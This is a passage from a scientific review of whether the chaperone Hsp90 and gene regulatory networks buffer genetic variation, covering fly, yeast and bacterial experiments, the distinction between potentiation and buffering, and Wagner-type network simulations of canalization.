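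An experimenter could easily mistake such an insertion for an old variant, as with the new mutations that Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues found in heated flies. Flies with a mutant copy of *Hsp83* may also come from a stock that has carried the mutation for many generations, which would give insertions time to accumulate.

Drug experiments avoid some of this difficulty. Milton and colleagues fed geldanamycin to larvae from an outbred stock without the mutation, and those larvae grew into adults with more variable bristle numbers. A new mutation in a larva's germline could affect its offspring's bristles but not its own. The result is therefore evidence against new germline mutations, but it does not show that old variants were responsible, because accidents of development could also explain the additional variation.

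Chen, Bradford and colleagues reported in 2012 that impairing Hsp90 also makes yeast chromosomes unstable, so that some cells gain or lose whole chromosomes, a condition called aneuploidy. An extra chromosome gives a cell more copies of hundreds of genes, which sometimes helps it survive stress. A yeast population could therefore adapt after losing Hsp90 activity even if it began with no hidden variants.

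Siegal and Masel argued against both alternatives on the grounds that the amount of Hsp90 matters. Halving it, as in Rutherford and Lindquist's flies, is enough to reveal cryptic variation. Mobilizing transposable elements appears to require a much greater reduction. Similarly, yeast chromosomes seem to become unstable only when Hsp90 activity falls below the levels that reveal cryptic variation.

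In a sensitive strain, mothers with one mutant copy of *Hsp83* or *piwi* had more offspring with eye outgrowths, but those with one mutant copy of *piwi* showed no increase in the activity of transposable elements. Siegal and Masel inferred from this that half the normal dose of Piwi, and by extension of Hsp90, is enough to suppress these elements but not the outgrowths.

This is a good argument that new insertions did not cause the outgrowths, but it depends on extending a result from *piwi* to *Hsp83*. It also does not establish that existing alleles caused them, since Sollars and colleagues attributed this kind of defect to chromatin. Siegal and Masel themselves note that Piwi also silences genes epigenetically.

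Their argument about Chen and Wagner's flies does not rely on *piwi*. Chen and Wagner had crossed the low-Hsp90 flies with ordinary ones several times before inbreeding them, which spread any new insertions from the original low-Hsp90 stock evenly between the two groups. A greater load of insertions is therefore unlikely to explain why flies with low Hsp90 declined faster.

The reply is less certain when we don't know how much Hsp90 has been reduced. A mutation that disables one copy of the gene roughly halves the dose, but geldanamycin may reduce activity by more or less than half, depending on how much of it a fly eats. A severe heat wave might cut the supply of Hsp90 by well over half, and existing variants could then become visible at the same time as transposable elements began to move.

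### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations differ in what the founders' DNA should contain and in what should happen when Hsp90 returns to normal.

| Cause of the new trait | DNA of the untreated founders | After Hsp90 recovers, without selection | Change that should remove the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old variants | Contains the alleles responsible | Trait usually disappears | Replacing those alleles |
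| Altered chromatin | Contains no relevant difference | Trait may last for some generations | Restoring the earlier chromatin state |
| New insertion | Lacks the insertion | Trait can persist in carriers | Removing the insertion |
| Aneuploidy | Has the normal set of chromosomes | Trait lasts until cells regain that set | Restoring the normal set |

An experimenter should sequence the founders before impairing Hsp90 and keep some of them, or their untreated descendants, for comparison. If a trait appears, crosses between affected and normal individuals can locate the alleles that influence it. Finding those alleles in the founders would show that they existed before Hsp90 was impaired. The most convincing further test is to put one of these alleles into a normal individual and see whether it has an effect only when Hsp90 is scarce.

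Research in yeast has come close to this standard. Siegal and Masel report that in 2010 Jarosz and Lindquist found a large store of Hsp90-dependent variation in yeast populations and mapped several existing alleles that produced new traits when Hsp90 was impaired. Those traits can be explained without new insertions or aneuploidy.

Repeating the treatment in separate families from the same strain also helps distinguish old variants from new insertions. Old variants that are common in the strain should produce similar defects in many families, whereas new insertions should usually produce different ones. Aneuploidy is harder to recognize this way, because the same stress may repeatedly favour cells with the same extra chromosome. Counting chromosomes is a more direct way to detect it.

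The important control for the altered-chromatin explanation is a strain that sequencing has shown to be almost genetically uniform. If the strain responds to selection, the experimenter can cross affected flies with normal ones and check whether any part of the genome is inherited with the trait. Finding none would favour an epigenetic explanation, though a small experiment could miss many alleles of weak effect. A heritable difference in chromatin near a relevant gene would be stronger evidence, especially if reversing that difference alone removed the trait.

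Finally, the experiment should include several levels of Hsp90 activity and measure the activity reached at each one. If new traits appear when activity falls by half, but transposable elements do not move and chromosome numbers stay normal, the dosage argument holds for that organism and those conditions. The deformed-eye lines of Carey and colleagues have passed only some of these tests. The 17 loci make a single new insertion an unlikely cause, but showing that the alleles at those loci are old would require DNA from the flies that founded the lines.

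## Does Hsp90 reduce the effects of mutations in general?

The experiments on flies, plants and yeast are good evidence that Hsp90 hides the effects of many genetic variants found in nature. Biologists have often concluded from this that Hsp90 makes organisms robust to mutations in general, which would mean that a new mutation has, on average, a larger effect when Hsp90 is scarce. This does not follow, because natural selection has already sorted the variants found in nature, as Hermisson and Wagner argued in 2004.

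Suppose Hsp90 alters the effects of 100 new mutations. It hides the effects of 30 and potentiates the other 70, which means those 70 have an effect only when Hsp90 is active. In normal individuals, selection can act on the 70 and removes most of them if they are harmful, while the 30 hidden mutations remain. An experimenter who then impairs Hsp90 sees up to 30 variants take effect and hardly any lose their effect, and may well conclude that Hsp90 is a buffer. Impairing Hsp90 before selection had acted would have exposed 30 effects and abolished 70.

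### Mutations that need Hsp90

The best-known examples of potentiation come from drug resistance. Fluconazole, a common antifungal drug, blocks an enzyme that fungi use to make part of their cell membranes. In 2005, Leah Cowen and Susan Lindquist exposed large populations of *Candida albicans*, a yeast that infects people, to the drug. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* reports that they obtained fewer resistant mutants when Hsp90 activity was low. Resistant strains from a patient also depended on high Hsp90 activity.

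In *Gim3 buffers and potentiates de novo mutations that affect fluconazole susceptibility*, Tawfeeq, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2026) report that the strains Cowen and Lindquist selected with a high dose of fluconazole all had mutations in the gene *ERG3*. These mutations prevent the buildup of toxic by-products that the drug normally causes in cells. Lowering Hsp90 made the strains sensitive to the drug again.

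Hsp90 acts through calcineurin, a client protein that regulates the cell's response to the drug, rather than by helping the mutant Erg3 protein to fold. *Genetic and Genomic Architecture of the Evolution of Resistance to Antifungal Drug* reports that resistance also depends on Hsp90 in strains from which *ERG3* has been deleted, which have no Erg3 protein to fold.

Other resistance mutations do not need Hsp90. Strains exposed to gradually rising doses of fluconazole acquired mutations in *PDR1*, which made them produce more of a pump that expels drugs. Lowering Hsp90 did not remove their resistance.

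These were new mutations, but the experimenters kept only those that produced resistance in cells with normal Hsp90, which excluded any mutation whose effect Hsp90 hid. The strains therefore show that potentiation happens, but not how common it is. The lower number of resistant mutants when Hsp90 was scarce is a fairer comparison, though it concerns only one trait.

Jarosz and Lindquist (2010), in *Hsp90 and Environmental Stress Transform the Adaptive Value of Natural Genetic Variation*, looked at many more traits by comparing the growth of 102 diverse yeast strains in various conditions, with normal and reduced Hsp90. According to *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness*, genetic mapping revealed 44 loci that affected growth only at normal levels of Hsp90 (potentiated) and 63 that did so only at reduced levels (buffered). If the two kinds were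 equally common and the loci independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time, so the excess of buffered loci is not convincing.

One of the potentiated traits was resistance to deoxycholate, a bile salt. One allele of the gene *PDR8* made yeast resistant, and inhibiting Hsp90 made the same yeast sensitive. Other traits that depend on *PDR8* did not change, so the Pdr8 protein apparently works without Hsp90. Another, unidentified gene probably connects *PDR8* and Hsp90.

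Crossing strains gives rare and common alleles an equal chance to show their effects, but it does not restore alleles that selection had already eliminated from both parents. Even a perfect count of buffered and potentiated loci in a cross would therefore not establish how Hsp90 changes the effects of new mutations.

### Yeast that selection had hardly touched

Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, tested new mutations directly, using 94 mutation-accumulation lines descended from one strain of baker's yeast. To make each line, other researchers had picked a colony at random, regardless of size, grown new colonies from it, and repeated this 100 times over about 2,000 generations. Each colony grew from one cell, so all its members inherited any mutations that cell carried, including moderately harmful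 ones.

Each line gained on average about four single-letter mutations, along with a larger number in short repeated sequences. The share of single-letter mutations that altered a protein was close to what would be expected by chance, which suggests that selection had removed few of them. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues experimented on versions of the lines with one copy of each gene, in which recessive mutations also have an effect.

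The researchers grew every line with and without geldanamycin, at a dose that barely slowed growth. They stained and photographed the cells and used software to measure 132 features, such as the distance from the nucleus to the cell wall. Many of these features vary together, so they combined them into 29 composite traits. Genetically identical cells also differ in shape, and a shortage of Hsp90 can increase these differences, so the researchers estimated variation within lines separately from variation between lines.

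When the drug inhibited Hsp90, the variance between lines clearly fell in seven of the 29 traits and clearly rose in none. If Hsp90 buffered new mutations, the lines should have become more different. With a 5 percent error rate, one or two false results among 29 traits would be unsurprising, but seven in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance.

The researchers repeated the experiment on four collections of natural and brewing yeasts and on the offspring of a cross.

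| Yeast | Number of lines | Had selection acted? | Differences between lines when Hsp90 was inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation-accumulation lines | 94 | Very little | Tended to shrink |
| Offspring of one cross | 78 | On the alleles, but not on their new combinations | Tended to shrink |
| Ale strains | 36 | Yes | Tended to grow |
| Strains from around the world | 24 | Yes | Tended to grow |
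| A related species, from English soil | 18 | Yes | Tended to grow |
| Single-copy versions of the soil strains | 18 | Yes | Tended to grow |

The last two collections share most of their alleles, so they are not independent. Still, tests with the same drug, dose and traits gave opposite results depending on whether selection had acted. Selection also appears to have limited variation in cell shape among the natural strains, because they varied not much more than the mutation-accumulation lines despite differing at far more places in their DNA.

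The founder of the mutation-accumulation lines might have responded unusually to the drug. The 78 lines from the cross descended from two other strains, and their variance fell in six traits and rose in none, which makes this explanation less likely. Both parents had survived selection, but their offspring carried combinations of alleles that had not been exposed to it.

A side effect of geldanamycin is also unlikely to explain these changes. Radicicol, a chemically unrelated Hsp90 inhibitor, changed the lines in nearly the same way, with a typical correlation of 0.95 between the two drugs' effects. Cutting the cells' growth short produced less similar changes, with a typical correlation of 0.76.

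Some selection must have remained in the accumulation lines, since a cell with a lethal mutation forms no colony. This selection would remove mutations that do harm when Hsp90 is active and spare those that Hsp90 hides. That would make Hsp90 look more like a buffer, but the researchers found the opposite.

One argument for treating cancer with Hsp90 inhibitors was that tumours carry many mutations and rely on Hsp90 to limit the harm. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues think their findings weaken that argument. The findings do not affect a simpler argument for the inhibitors, which is that some proteins that drive tumour growth are clients of Hsp90.

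### Line crossing and line spreading

Buffering and potentiation were only a small part of what Hsp90 did in these experiments. For 27 of the 29 traits, the effect of inhibiting Hsp90 differed among the accumulation lines. For example, inhibition hardly changed the distance between the nucleus and the cell wall in the founding strain, but reduced it in some of the lines and increased it in others.

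Such an interaction can change how far apart the strains' trait values are, which geneticists call line spreading, or change the order of those values, which they call line crossing. The names come from graphs in which a straight line joins each strain's values under the two conditions. The table gives an imaginary example of each, with four yeast strains and a trait that averages 10.

| Yeast line | Spreading: normal Hsp90 | Spreading: impaired Hsp90 | Crossing: normal Hsp90 | Crossing: impaired Hsp90 |
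|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| C | 10.5 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| D | 12 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Variance | 2.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

In the spreading example, impairing Hsp90 doubles each line's distance from 10 and keeps the lines in the same order, so normal Hsp90 is a buffer. In the crossing example, impairing Hsp90 changes every line by at least three units, but the variance stays the same. Hsp90 therefore has a large effect on each line without making the lines more or less alike.

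The variance due to the interaction can be divided between the two. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations among lines under the two conditions, and *r* is the correlation between the lines' values in one condition and in the other, then

V_interaction = (σ₁ − σ₂)²/2 + σ₁σ₂(1 − *r*)

The first term measures spreading and the second measures crossing. In the spreading example, *r* is 1, so the second term is zero. In the crossing example, the standard deviations are equal, so the first term is zero. In the yeast experiments, crossing accounted for most of the interaction in every collection.

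Selection can make crossing look like buffering. Suppose that, while Hsp90 is normal, selection eliminates any line with a value below 8 or above 12. In the crossing example, this removes A and D and leaves B and C, with values of 9 and 11 and a variance of 1. Impairing Hsp90 moves them to 14 and 6, which raises the variance to 16. Spreading accounts for 36 percent of the interaction among the survivors, compared with none among the original four lines. Hsp90 therefore appears to be a strong buffer, although its effect on B and C is the same as it was before selection.

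The yeast data fit this account. Spreading made up a small share of the interaction in all the collections, and the smallest share in the accumulation lines and the offspring of the cross. The sketch also shows that Hsp90 can give a false impression of buffering without potentiating most mutations, as long as it changes the effects of many mutations in different directions.

### A histone that steadies cells

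An earlier experiment with the same design tested another candidate buffer, the histone H2A.Z, which can replace one of the usual histones and affects the activity of many genes. It was a promising candidate because genetically identical yeast cells vary more in shape without it. Many biologists expected that a gene that protects cells from random disturbances would also protect them from mutations.

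One study deleted *HTZ1*, the gene for H2A.Z, from copies of 79 yeast mutation-accumulation lines. Within lines, cells without the gene varied more in all 33 composite traits, convincingly so in 30. The variance between lines clearly changed in only nine traits, rising without the gene in four and falling in five. Changes in how the lines ranked typically accounted for 99.9 percent of the interaction between line and deletion.

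H2A.Z therefore protects cell shape against chance disturbances, but shows no general tendency to protect it against mutations. Similarly, Milton and colleagues found that genetically near-identical fly brothers varied more when they had less Hsp90, but this doesn't show that Hsp90 also protects flies from new mutations.

The H2A.Z and Hsp90 studies count as only partial replications of each other, because both used lines from the same mutation-accumulation experiment and Mark Siegal is an author of both papers.

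### The case for buffering

Hsp90 reduces the effects of some mutations that selection has not filtered. In 2011, Burga and colleagues studied worms with a mutation that disables the gene *tbx-9*. The mutation deforms only some larvae, even though the worms are genetically alike. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* reports that about 70 percent of embryos with low Hsp90 expression developed abnormally, while the mutation did much less harm in those with high expression.

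The worms' Hsp90 levels differed by chance rather than because of a drug, so ordinary fluctuations appear to be large enough to matter. The mutation leaves no working Tbx-9 protein, so Hsp90 must compensate indirectly. But this is one mutation, chosen because its effect is conspicuous and variable, so it cannot show how Hsp90 affects mutations on average.

A screen in yeast has the same limitation. In *A genetic screen for Hsp90-Bufferable mutants in yeast essential genes*, Hoeffner, Leu and Tsai randomly mutated one gene, *CBF5*, and compared the mutants' growth at normal and reduced levels of Hsp90. They found several mutants that Hsp90 buffers, but because the screen was designed to find buffered mutants, we can't tell from the result whether they outnumber potentiated ones.

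Defenders of buffering also point to variants in DNA that controls genes. *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* cites recent yeast work by Jakobson and colleagues, which found that Hsp90 buffers such regulatory variants, especially around genes whose dose matters to the cell. Variants outside the protein-coding parts of genes made up the largest share of those that Hsp90 buffered. Hsp90 probably acts on these variants through client proteins that switch genes on and off. It cannot be refolding a faulty protein, because the variants do not alter any protein's sequence.

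*Differential Hsp90-dependent gene expression is strain-specific and common among yeast strains* (Hung, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence for such a route. Inhibiting Hsp90 in five diverse strains changed the activity of many genes in some strains but not in others, partly because the proteins that control those genes responded differently. Both studies help explain how one chaperone can influence variants all over the genome. However, they concern natural variants, so they support the claim that Hsp90 hides standing variation but provide no evidence for or against the claim about new mutations.

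Better evidence that a chaperone can buffer new mutations comes from GroEL, a chaperone in bacteria. Experimenters let bacteria accumulate mutations under weak selection and then made them produce extra GroEL. The extra GroEL improved the growth of the mutated bacteria but not of their unmutated ancestor. This result avoids the main objection to the older Hsp90 experiments. However, the usual amount of GroEL may not have the same effect.

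*Genes involved in protein folding and chromatin organization buffer genetic variation* describes a genome-wide search in yeast that measured the growth of 1.8 million mutated strains. Deleting any of a small set of genes increased the effects of both new mutations and standing variants. One of these genes, *GIM3*, encodes part of a chaperone that helps fold the proteins of the cell's internal skeleton. If the finding holds up, some genes do make yeast more robust to new mutations, whether or not Hsp90 does.

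Even *GIM3* has opposite effects on different traits, and for fluconazole resistance it is a potentiator. Tawfeeq and colleagues used a chemical to cause roughly 100 mutations in each yeast cell and then exposed the cells to fluconazole. Cells with *GIM3* produced about four times as many resistant colonies as cells without it, and more than 80 percent of the resistant mutants needed the gene to grow well in the drug.

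Without the drug, mutated cells that lacked *GIM3* formed smaller colonies than mutated cells that had it. Tawfeeq and colleagues also call this potentiation. But if the mutations slow growth more when the gene is missing, the gene normally reduces their effect, and most geneticists would call that buffering.

Part of the dispute over Hsp90 is also about terminology. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* defines a buffer gene as one that influences the effects of an unusually wide range of variants, including by enlarging them (potentiation). Hsp90 would therefore meet this definition even if it enlarged more effects than it reduced. Schell and colleagues prefer to call it a global modifier, a term that doesn't specify whether it enlarges or reduces effects. Neither term settles whether new mutations have smaller effects on average when Hsp90 is active, but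 for yeast cell shape they do not.

### From yeast cells to flies

That answer is based on mutations from a single founding strain and new combinations of alleles from a single cross. The traits describe the shape of individual cells, and a mutation can slow a cell's growth without changing its shape. Hsp90 might therefore buffer mutations that affect survival even though it does not buffer those that affect shape. The bacterial experiments and the search that identified *GIM3* measured growth, which may be one reason their results differ.

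The dose could also matter. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues used 8.5 micromoles of geldanamycin per litre, while earlier experiments on yeast used between 5 and 200. Mildly inhibiting Hsp90 is the right way to test what it does in slightly stressed cells, but severe inhibition might leave so many proteins unfolded that most mutations would do more harm.

Flies and plants also build their bodies through long chains of signals between cells, many of which involve clients of Hsp90. A yeast cell has little like this. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* lists six studies of how candidate buffer genes affect new mutations, which cover yeasts, bacteria and worms but not flies or plants.

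The answer could well be different for bristle number. Flies have four scutellar bristles over an unusually wide range of Rendel's underlying scale. If a shortage of Hsp90 narrows that range, mutations that shift a fly along the scale in either direction become more likely to change the number of bristles, and Hsp90 is a true buffer for that trait. The nine lines that Milton and colleagues studied cannot settle the question, because they came from a wild population in which selection had already acted. A test would need fly lines that had accumulated mutations under weak selection, each examined with and without a mutant copy of *Hsp83*.

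## Buffering and release in gene networks

Development may buffer a trait even if Hsp90 plays no part. *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* describes two kinds of explanation for canalization. One relies on particular genes, such as those for Hsp90 and other chaperones. The other attributes canalization to how genes regulate one another, which would make a special buffering protein unnecessary. Both could be true of the same trait, since Hsp90 can buffer variants indirectly.

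### A model of genes as switches

Many genes make proteins that turn other genes on or off. Andreas Wagner (1996), in *Genetic redundancy caused by gene duplications and its evolution in networks*, modelled a small group of such genes in one part of an embryo. Each gene is either on (+1) or off (−1), so a list of these numbers (a vector) describes the activity of the whole group. Each entry *w_ij* in a table (a matrix) gives how strongly gene *j* affects gene *i*, with positive values for activation and negative values for repression. Mutations in the DNA that controls gene *i* change the numbers in row *i*.

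Genes outside the group set the starting activity. At each step, every gene adds up its inputs and takes the sign of the sum:

s_i(t + 1) = sign(Σ_j w_ij s_j(t))

The updating repeats until the pattern of activity stops changing, and this final pattern is the phenotype. With some matrices the pattern cycles instead of settling. In most work with the model, this counts as a failure of development, and the individual does not survive.

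Three genes are enough to show how such a network can hide a genetic difference. Suppose genes 1 and 3 each keep themselves on. Gene 2 is initially off and receives an input of 2 from gene 1 and an input of *w* from gene 3. Half the population has *w* = −1 and the other half has *w* = +1. Deleting gene 1 means setting all its effects to zero.

| | From gene 1 | From gene 3 | Sum | Gene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
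| Intact, *w* = −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | On |
| Intact, *w* = +1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | On |
| Gene 1 deleted, *w* = −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Off |
| Gene 1 deleted, *w* = +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | On |

In the intact network, gene 2 turns on after one update whichever version of *w* an individual has, and nothing changes after that. Deleting gene 1 turns gene 2 off in half the population. Gene 1 is a capacitor simply because it activates gene 2 strongly.

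In this network, gene 1 also protects against new mutations. If a mutation replaces *w* with a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum falls below zero about 2 percent of the time with gene 1 and 50 percent of the time without it.

Adding a fourth gene to the network can reverse this result. Suppose the gene is always on and gives gene 2 an input of −2. The inputs from genes 1 and 4 now cancel, so gene 2 is off in individuals with *w* = −1 and on in those with *w* = +1. If gene 1 is missing, the sums are −3 and −1 and gene 2 is off in everyone, so gene 1 is now a potentiator. Regulation can thus hide or reveal a difference depending on the other inputs, and finding out which is more common requires simulating many networks.

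### Robustness without a favoured phenotype

Waddington thought that canalization evolved because selection favoured a particular form. Andreas Wagner found support for this in the model in *Does Evolutionary Plasticity Evolve?* (1997). After long periods of stabilizing selection on the final pattern of activity, a substantially smaller fraction of mutations changed that pattern.

Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, asked whether the favoured pattern was necessary. They simulated populations of 500 individuals, each with a network of ten genes, for 400 generations. Every population began as copies of one random network whose activity settled. An offspring took each gene's set of inputs from one parent or the other, and about one offspring in ten had a mutation that replaced an input with a new random number. Offspring whose activity did not settle within 100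 updates died. In some runs, individuals whose final pattern differed more from the founder's were also less likely to survive.

To measure robustness, the researchers altered one input at random in each individual and recorded how much the final pattern changed, repeating this ten times. Selection had not acted on these mutations, so the test measures mutational robustness directly. Sensitivity to mutation fell quickly under strong selection for the founder's pattern and about as quickly under weaker selection. It also fell without selection for any pattern, although the patterns then drifted far from the founder's.

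Selection still acted in these last runs, because networks that failed to settle left no descendants. Huerta-Sanchez and Durrett (2006), in *Wagner's Canalization Model*, explain the result as selection for having more viable offspring. The strength of this selection can be roughly estimated from Siegal and Bergman's figures. In networks with three quarters of the possible connections, activity could still settle after 73 percent of mutations at the start of the runs and after 95 percent of mutations 400 generations later. If one offspring in ten has a mutation, the original networks lose 2.7 percent of their offspring to mutation and the evolved ones lose 0.5 percent. The evolved networks therefore have about 2 percent more surviving offspring, ignoring losses caused by mixing the parents' genes.

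Robustness still grew when Siegal and Bergman let each pair of parents keep producing offspring until one settled, so differences in family size were not essential. Sensitivity also declined when they left mutations that prevented settling out of the measurement, which means robustness did not grow only because fewer mutations prevented settling.

Huerta-Sanchez and Durrett studied networks of two genes, which are simple enough to classify completely. The signs of the sums and differences of each gene's two inputs define 16 equally likely kinds of network, six of which settle from the chosen starting point. One of the six is the least likely to fail when an offspring receives one gene's inputs from another parent. This kind makes up a sixth of random networks that settle, but it made up 55 percent of the evolved population. Selection had favoured no particular pattern of activity, and this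 kind became common because it lost the fewest offspring.

They found that robustness also grew in larger networks, with and without recombination, as long as the population was large enough. If population size times mutation rate is small, nearly everyone has the same network at any one time. Few offspring are then lost to mutation, and the population drifts among viable networks regardless of how robust they are.

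Siegal and Bergman concluded that biologists should not assume that stabilizing selection causes a trait's canalization unless they can demonstrate such selection on that trait. They admitted that it is hard to think of a natural case in which development must reach a stable state but it does not matter which one, though they suggested a species colonizing a territory with almost unlimited resources. The simulations are more useful for separating the effects of stabilizing selection from those of the need for development to reach a stable state, since the two usually act together. Even when selection favours one form, this need for stability could produce much of the robustness.

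### Deleting genes at random

Bergman and Siegal (2003), in *Evolutionary capacitance as a general feature of complex gene networks*, used the same kind of model to study what happens when a network loses a gene. They ran 100 simulations, again with ten genes, 500 individuals and 400 generations, but with strong selection for the founder's pattern. By the end, nearly all individuals had that pattern. Bergman and Siegal then deleted each gene in turn from every individual and compared each population missing a gene with the same population intact. The intact population was more variable in only four of the 1,000 comparisons.

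The deletions produced different patterns in different individuals, so the populations had accumulated genetic differences that had been hidden while the networks were intact. The favoured pattern was generally still the most common one after a deletion, which means many networks could lose a gene without changing their pattern. The result was similar when a few genes regulated many others, as seems to happen in yeast.

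This comparison has the weakness that Hermisson and Wagner identified, because selection had already sorted the variants in the intact populations. The 996 increases show that almost any gene in the model can act as a capacitor for standing variation, but they do not measure how many deletions made networks more sensitive to new mutations.

A second test avoided this difficulty by disturbing single networks instead of comparing individuals. To simulate environmental noise, the researchers randomly altered each network's starting activity and measured how much its final pattern varied. Of 500 random networks, 434 varied less than their versions with a gene deleted before evolution, and 479 did after it. The populations had become less sensitive to both noise and mutation, even though they had evolved without selection for a particular pattern. Part of the intact networks' advantage may exist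 because the researchers used only random networks whose activity settled as founders.

Bergman and Siegal also changed the favoured pattern, so that three of the ten genes had to switch, and let some populations acquire mutations that disabled genes and occasionally restored them. These populations reached the new pattern in 314 generations on average, compared with 391 for populations without such mutations. When the pattern changed at the beginning, before hidden variation could build up, the averages were 379 and 461, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit might depend on accumulated hidden variation. But the gains were similar, at 77 and 82 generations, so there is little reason to think that the benefit differed. Disabling a gene is itself a large mutation, and it might speed up adaptation without releasing hidden variation.

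### What the models leave out

Siegal and Bergman's model assumes that the amount of a protein follows directly from the activity of its gene and that mutations never alter the protein itself. It therefore omits protein folding, the step at which Hsp90 acts. The simulations can show that buffering is possible without chaperones, but not how much chaperones contribute in a real cell. Mutations in the model can strengthen or weaken existing connections between genes but cannot create new ones, and a mutated connection's new strength is unrelated to its old one. The model also has no tissues that grow or signal to each other.

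Huerta-Sanchez and Durrett point out that if "off" is written as −1, a repressor that is off activates its target, because its negative effect is multiplied by −1. Writing "off" as 0 is more realistic, because a gene that is off then has no effect. Among a million random networks of ten genes, 7.1 percent settled with −1 and 32.3 percent with 0. Both types of network still became more robust as they evolved.

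Pinho, Borenstein and Feldman (2012), in *Most Networks in Wagner's Model Are Cycling*, note that earlier studies usually treated cycling networks as unstable and did not let them survive. If only 7 percent of networks settle into a steady state, this rule excludes most possible networks from the simulations. The rule is reasonable for genes that fix the identity of a body part, but not for genes that control cell division or daily rhythms, whose activity has to cycle.

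Pinho and colleagues also found that networks with fewer connections are more likely to settle. This is compatible with Siegal and Bergman's finding that densely connected networks evolved the greatest robustness. A dense network is less likely to settle, but a population of dense networks that do settle responds more strongly to selection against failure to settle. Siegal and Bergman's dense networks were not especially robust before they evolved.

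### Deletions in living yeast

The simulations predict that deleting almost any gene should make cells more variable. As a first check, Bergman and Siegal used published measurements of gene activity in yeast. Activity varied more among 53 strains that each lacked a gene than among 63 normal controls, even for genes that did not appear to be regulated by any of the missing ones. However, because each strain lacked a different gene, many small indirect effects of the deletions could also have increased the variation.

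Levy and Siegal (2008), in *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, compared cells within each strain, which removes this problem. They used measurements of 220 cell-shape features in about 200 cells from each of 4,718 strains, each lacking one gene. Because the spread of a feature often depends on its average, they fitted a curve relating the two and recorded how far each strain's spread lay above or below it. They then selected 70 features that did not largely repeat one another and scored each strain by the 35 in which its spread was greatest.

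Unusually high scores were found in 502 strains. By shuffling the data, the researchers estimated that about a third of these were false positives, leaving about 330 genes, or 7 percent of those tested. They then photographed 50 of the highest-scoring strains again, along with 50 others, and the high-scoring strains were again clearly more variable.

All the cells of a strain come from the same stock and should be genetically alike, so the screen measured sensitivity to chance and to small differences in surroundings, not genetic variation. Strains missing a gene that normally protects DNA are exceptions. Cells without *RAD27* mutate often, and they were no longer unusually variable when the researchers grew them for fewer generations. About a quarter of the capacitors help keep chromosomes stable. Levy and Siegal found that high rates of chromosome rearrangement were neither necessary nor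 sufficient for high variability, but they did not rule out every kind of genetic change in these strains.

The seven percent found in yeast is not directly comparable with the model's "almost any gene", though it is far lower. In the yeast screen, a gene counted only if its loss affected many features at once, whereas in the model any increase in variance was enough. The screen also left out genes that yeast cannot live without.

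A network explanation fits the capacitor genes fairly well. Their proteins tend to interact with many others, and the genes themselves have many partners, where the cell dies only if both genes are deleted. Nearly 60 percent of the genes with more than 100 such partners were capacitors. Levy and Siegal suggest that other genes partly compensate for a missing capacitor, so the cell survives but functions less reliably. Most of the deletions did not severely slow growth, and 79 percent of the strains with one set of chromosomes grew at more than 80 percent of the normal rate.

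Neither of yeast's two Hsp90 genes qualified as a capacitor, but this is weak evidence against Hsp90 as a buffer because deleting one gene leaves the other in place. Variation in yeast can also be exposed without deleting genes. The prion [PSI+], a self-perpetuating form of a protein, is another proposed capacitor.

### From noise to genetic differences

The histone H2A.Z protects yeast cells from noise but not, in general, from new mutations. However, Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, found that across all the nonessential genes, those that protected yeast against environmental or chance disturbances usually also buffered genetic changes, and about equally well. Because a tendency across thousands of genes can be a poor guide to any one of them, each of Levy and Siegal's capacitors needs its own test with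 genetic differences.

Bader, Wilkening and colleagues measured genetic buffering without deleting any genes (*Negative feedback buffers effects of regulatory variants*, 2015). In negative feedback, a gene's product reduces the gene's own activity, so an excess partly corrects itself. The researchers crossed a laboratory strain of yeast with a wild one and looked for genes whose two versions differed in activity because of differences in nearby DNA.

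In a hybrid cell, feedback acts equally on both versions of a gene because they share the same surroundings. The ratio of their activities therefore measures the effect of the DNA difference without buffering. Each of the hybrid's offspring has only one version, and feedback can raise the activity of a weak version or lower that of a strong one. If feedback buffers the difference, the ratio across a large pool of offspring should be closer to one than in the hybrid.

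Among 984 genes with a clear difference in the hybrid, the difference was typically about 15 percent smaller in the offspring on a logarithmic scale, so a twofold difference would shrink to about 1.8-fold. Highly active genes showed no buffering on average, while the effect was stronger in genes with low or moderate activity, especially those yeast needs to survive.

This is good evidence that ordinary regulation buffers genetic differences in a living organism, though only modestly for a single gene. Feedback should correct an excess whether the DNA difference behind it is old or new, so the objection about standing variants applies less to this finding. But the method cannot fully separate feedback from the effects of neighbouring genes that offspring inherit along with the one under study. If selection had favoured neighbours that compensate for a harmful variant, the result would look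 the same.

### Canalizing functions

Mathematicians use the word "canalizing" for a property of a single gene's response to its inputs. In a Boolean network, every gene is either 1 (on) or 0 (off), and a rule called a Boolean function gives its next state for each combination of inputs. Kadelka (2025), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, calls such a function canalizing if one value of one input is enough to fix the output, whatever the other inputs are. The output must also be able to change when that input has its other value. His example is a gene that is on if *x*₁ is on, or if *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both on:

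| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

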